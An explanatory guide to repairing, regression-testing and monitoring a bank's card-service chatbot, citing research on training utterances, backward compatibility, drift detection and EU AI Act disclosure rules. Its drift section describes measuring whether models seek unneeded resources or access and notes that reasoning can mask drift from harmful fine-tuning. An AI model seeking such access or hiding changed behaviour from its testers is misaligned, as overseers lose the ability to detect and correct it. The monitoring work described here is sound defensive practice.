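Staff who have never trained a chatbot can write usable examples for an intent classifier. Piorkowski, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Guidance for Writing Training Utterances for Conversational Agents*, first interviewed six professionals who wrote such examples. Most had no background in machine learning and had learned by trial and error. One called the process "very blackbox", and another said a new colleague needed three to six months to become useful. They also said that the first examples seldom sound like real customers' messages, which the team sees only once the chatbot is live.

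The researchers then asked 187 employees of a technology company to write messages for card-related intents, including "Lost or Stolen Card" and "Order Physical Card". Everyone wrote at least ten messages for one intent with only a list of tips, then at least ten for another intent with extra help. Half got automatic feedback on each message, such as a warning that two messages used similar words. The others could search about 100 sample messages by other people. The researchers pooled each group's messages, trained a four-intent classifier on them, and tested it on real banking queries.

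| Messages used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feedback group, tips only | 91.3% |
| Feedback group, with feedback | 90.0% |
| Samples group, tips only | 88.1% |
| Samples group, with samples | 92.5% |
| Real banking queries | 95.6% |

Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that feedback and samples work about equally well, but their results were better for samples. Accuracy was slightly lower with feedback than without it, and people took 86.5 seconds longer and reported more mental effort. People given samples finished slightly sooner. The study compared each classifier only with random guessing, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Each classifier was also trained on over 900 messages by more than 90 people, so one trained on ten messages by one member of the bank's team would probably do worse.

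One tip was to put only one request in each message, and the feedback tool flagged messages that might contain two. A team that followed this advice strictly would remove "I lost my card and need a new one", although customers do write like that. The bank should keep such messages and label them with the action that has to come first. Some platforms help find the resulting conflicting labels. ServiceNow's *Cross-model Conflict Review* describes a screen that lists similar messages with different intents and lets the user ignore, delete or edit them, then retrain and check again.

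### Testing that the repair broke nothing else

A repair can raise a chatbot's overall accuracy and still spoil replies that customers rely on. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues measured this on the Banking77 messages in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). They trained a classifier on 700 messages, added 300 more and trained it again. Accuracy on 4,000 test messages rose from 82.8% to 86.2%, but the classifier now got about 120 messages wrong (3.0% of the test set) that it had got right before. In a second test they added seven new intents, and 2.8% of the messages went from right to wrong.

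Training the new classifier from the old one, instead of from the original pretrained model, cut these losses to 1.6% and 1.8%. The researchers then mixed the two sets of parameters:

mixed parameters = α × old parameters + (1 − α) × new parameters

A higher α keeps more of the old behaviour, and the developer can adjust it without retraining. The mixture reduced the losses to 0.8% and 1.0%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the fully retrained classifier. Mixing makes damage less likely, but the team still has to check for it.

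A regression test reruns old, known cases after every change. The bank could set one up as follows.

1. The staff collect several hundred real messages covering every intent and write down the right action for each. They include plenty of near neighbours of the fault, such as worn-out cards, cards that haven't arrived and cards that someone else has used.
2. The developer keeps these messages out of training and tracing.
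3. After a repair, the developer runs the old and new chatbots on all of them and lists every message that went from right to wrong.
4. The staff read that list. The new version can't go live if it leaves a lost card active or blocks a working one, however much the average has improved.
5. Each new complaint joins the test once the team has settled the right answer.

Chatbot platforms already support much of this. Oracle's *Intent Training and Testing* explains how to save a message with its expected intent and rerun it against later versions, including after the chatbot has gone live. Manning's *Improving weak understanding for traditional AI*, a chapter from a practitioners' handbook, recommends making small changes and testing after each one, which also makes it easier to identify a harmful change.

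The developer should also retrain once without the repair. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that some answers go from right to wrong even after the slightest change to the training process. Without this comparison, the developer might blame the repair for new errors that any retraining would have caused. If the chatbot is a language model, the developer should send each message several times and check the chatbot's action rather than its wording, which will vary.

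The test has to cover the whole chatbot as well as the repaired part, because errors pass between components. If the bank's policy component learned from conversations in which the classifier often mistook lost cards for replacement requests, it may have learned to ask "Is your old card lost?" after every "replace card" label. Once the classifier improves, the policy may receive labels it has rarely seen. The developer can find such problems by entering the correct label by hand and checking how the later components respond.

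### What to record

The team can trace a decision months later only if it has kept the right records. With each reply, it should store either the following items or a version number that leads to them.

| Record | Why the team will need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | To rerun the message on the same model |
| The version of the training data, with a permanent number and a source for each example | To find a traced example after somebody has edited or moved it |
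| Training settings, random seeds and the order of the examples | To run a removal test in which only the data differ |
| Checkpoints and the optimiser's records | To use methods that follow the training run |
| The system prompt and the list of tools | To rule out an instruction as the cause |
| Retrieved text, exactly as the model received it | To rule out a help page that has since changed |
| Every component's output, such as the intent probabilities and slot values | To find the first component that went wrong |
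| Sampling and reasoning settings | To rerun the message under the same conditions |
| Each repair, with its author, reason and test results | To undo it, or to explain it to a regulator |

Training records are the hardest to recover later. A developer who delivers only the finished model may already have deleted the checkpoints, so the bank should ask for them in the contract.

### What to watch

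Google Cloud advises chatbot teams to check real conversations shortly after release, after every significant change, and periodically after that. Nobody can read them all, but the training data can help the team choose which to read.

Some customer messages resemble nothing in the training data. For a classifier, the developer can find these by measuring the distance from each new message to the closest training message, and send the most distant ones to the staff every week. The chatbot may have handled a distant message correctly, and this check would have missed the lost-card mistake, because a mislabelled training message with the same words was close by. The team should therefore also look at messages whose closest training messages have conflicting labels.

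A few training examples may also cause many complaints. Suppose the developer traces 40 complaints in one pass and finds the same conversation among the top 20 examples for 15 of them. Odd examples can rank highly for almost any reply, so the developer should also trace 40 correct replies on similar subjects. If the conversation is in the top 20 for only one of those replies, the staff should read it. If it appears as often as it did for the complaints, its high ranking is only weak evidence that it caused them.

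### Detecting drift after an update

A chatbot's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the model, or when the bank's own repair has an unexpected side effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats detecting such changes as a measurement problem, in which the instrument must be checked before it is used.

The instrument is a fixed set of questions about one tendency, and another language model sorts the answers. One set has 30 questions in six wordings each, and tests whether a model turns down chances to gain resources or access that its task doesn't need. Kaplan first asked the same model every question twice, so any difference between the two runs was noise. He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice in which he set the share of subtly harmful answers. One of them,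 Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how far its share of acceptable answers fell below that of the same model trained only on good advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the instrument could reliably detect falls of about 3 points or more, so the first three rows show no detectable change. With reasoning off, the same model had clearly drifted. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift at the 75% level. An operator who tests a chatbot with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money could release a fault that the test missed, so the bank should test both settings.

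With reasoning off, and on the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation, so a better judge would not have helped much. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. The drift also did not show up in a single score across seven tendencies, because it was concentrated in one or two of them.

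The bank can estimate the precision of its own test before it starts. If a chatbot makes a mistake on a share *p* of *n* unrelated test messages, the smallest change that a comparison of two versions would detect four times out of five is roughly:

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 lost-card messages and a mistake rate of 10%, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is about 12 percentage points. With 400 messages, it is about 6. Comparing the two versions' answers to each message can make the test more sensitive. If the test finds no difference, the team should report how large a change it could have missed.

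This kind of test shows that behaviour has changed, but not which training example caused the change. To trace the cause, Kaplan recommends fine-tuning twice, with and without the suspect data, and comparing the results. His study covered two small models and drift he had caused on purpose. It did not cover closed models or suppliers' updates, which many operators need to monitor.

### When the supplier holds the data or changes the model

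A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The bank can ask for a fixed, dated version and for advance notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also run its regression test on a schedule, since a supplier may not announce every change.

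The supplier's training data is harder to get. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template covers public and private datasets, material from the web, synthetic data, and data from the provider's own users.

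*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports on a search for published summaries in January 2026. The search found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Anthropic has since published a summary for Claude Opus 5. The paper scored the documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss Apertus models' summary did best on transparency, with 93%, and Microsoft's document scored 33%.

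Even with a perfect summary, the bank could not trace the lost-card reply, because a summary describes sources rather than individual examples. But the bank could use it to check whether the supplier trained on users' conversations before sending the supplier any.

The EU is introducing these rules in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of new general-purpose models must publish a training summary |
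| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules for these models, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have published summaries for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

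Blankvoort and colleagues give the dates for the summaries. The dates for chatbots and high-risk systems come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, which takes account of the EU's recent postponement of the high-risk rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Commission won't audit the training content itself, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. 高 also reports a complaints channel for companies that build on another provider's model, which a bank might use if the documentation it receives is inadequate.

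The oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. A chatbot that only blocks and orders cards would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses customers' creditworthiness would. The bank would still benefit from following the same rules for the card chatbot, because a person without the authority to stop it can do little about a bad update.

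### Privacy, cost and alerts that staff can't judge

The conversations most useful for repairs contain customers' names, losses and spending. The bank can rely on them less by having staff write the training messages. In the experiment by Piorkowski and colleagues, classifiers trained on employees' messages were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on real queries. Part of that gap probably arose because the real training queries came from the same collection as the test queries. Monitoring still requires real conversations, but the bank can restrict access to the originals and show staff only redacted copies. When the bank deletes a customer's conversation, it should keep the example's number and the date of deletion, so that a later search shows that an example is missing. The model keeps whatever it learned from that conversation until the developer retrains it.

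Developers can sometimes trace a larger model's decisions with a smaller model, which takes less computation. Luo and colleagues ranked the training examples with their 1-billion-parameter model and used that ranking to choose replies to rewrite for the three larger models. The effect varied, but the chosen examples generally worked much better than random ones. The rankings from the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 models shared only 41.5% of the most supportive examples and 49.5% of the most opposing ones, so different examples can evidently produce the same repair. The bank's developer could search with a small model, but should run the removal and regression tests on the model that customers use.

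The bank's staff cannot judge an alert such as "drift of 4.7 points in intent 12". It is better to show them five customer messages, with the old and new replies side by side, and ask whether each new reply follows the bank's rules. The developer should set the alert threshold by testing the unchanged chatbot against itself. At the usual 5% level, a weekly check would still raise two or three false alarms a year, so the first response to an alarm should be to repeat the check. The developer can also add a known number of faulty conversations to the training data of a private copy, then check that the alarm goes off and that the staff recognise the fault.

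### Building decisions that people can read

Wahde and Virgolin (2021), in *The five Is*, argue that developers should build chatbots whose decisions people can read from the start, so that tracing isn't needed. They would let neural networks recognise what the user wants and vary the wording of the reply, but the decision should be a sequence of simple, named steps that the chatbot can also give as its explanation. They would keep facts separate from these steps, let non-experts teach the chatbot new procedures in conversation, and have it ask questions to fill gaps in its knowledge.

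The paper's main example is a chatbot that answers "Which is the second largest city in France?" It finds all the French cities, sorts them by population in ascending order and names the second one, so it returns the second smallest city. The same error appears in the chatbot's explanation and in the sample conversation that teaches it the procedure. The error supports the paper's argument about safe design, because a reader can find it without tracing or retraining anything, and fix it by changing "ascending" to "descending". But it also shows that people can write a readable procedure, explain it and still not notice that it is wrong.

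For the bank, the readable version would be a rule to block a lost card before ordering a new one. This would not have prevented the original mistake, which came from the classifier. Wahde and Virgolin still permit a neural network there, though they ask developers to look for ways to limit the risk. The bank could limit it with one more rule that makes the chatbot ask "Is your old card lost or stolen?" before it orders any card. The rule would also work with a language model if the card-ordering tool could not run without an answer. Customers with worn-out cards would have to answer an extra question, but the bank would no longer depend on the model interpreting the first message correctly.

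Wahde and Virgolin concede that it is "far from clear" whether their design could match the performance of neural networks, and they leave open which steps a chatbot would need for complicated procedures. This doubt about capability has grown stronger since 2021, because language models now handle long and varied requests that nobody has broken down into steps in advance. A bank can write readable rules for the few actions where a mistake would be serious, such as sending a card or closing an account, and leave the rest of the conversation to a language model.
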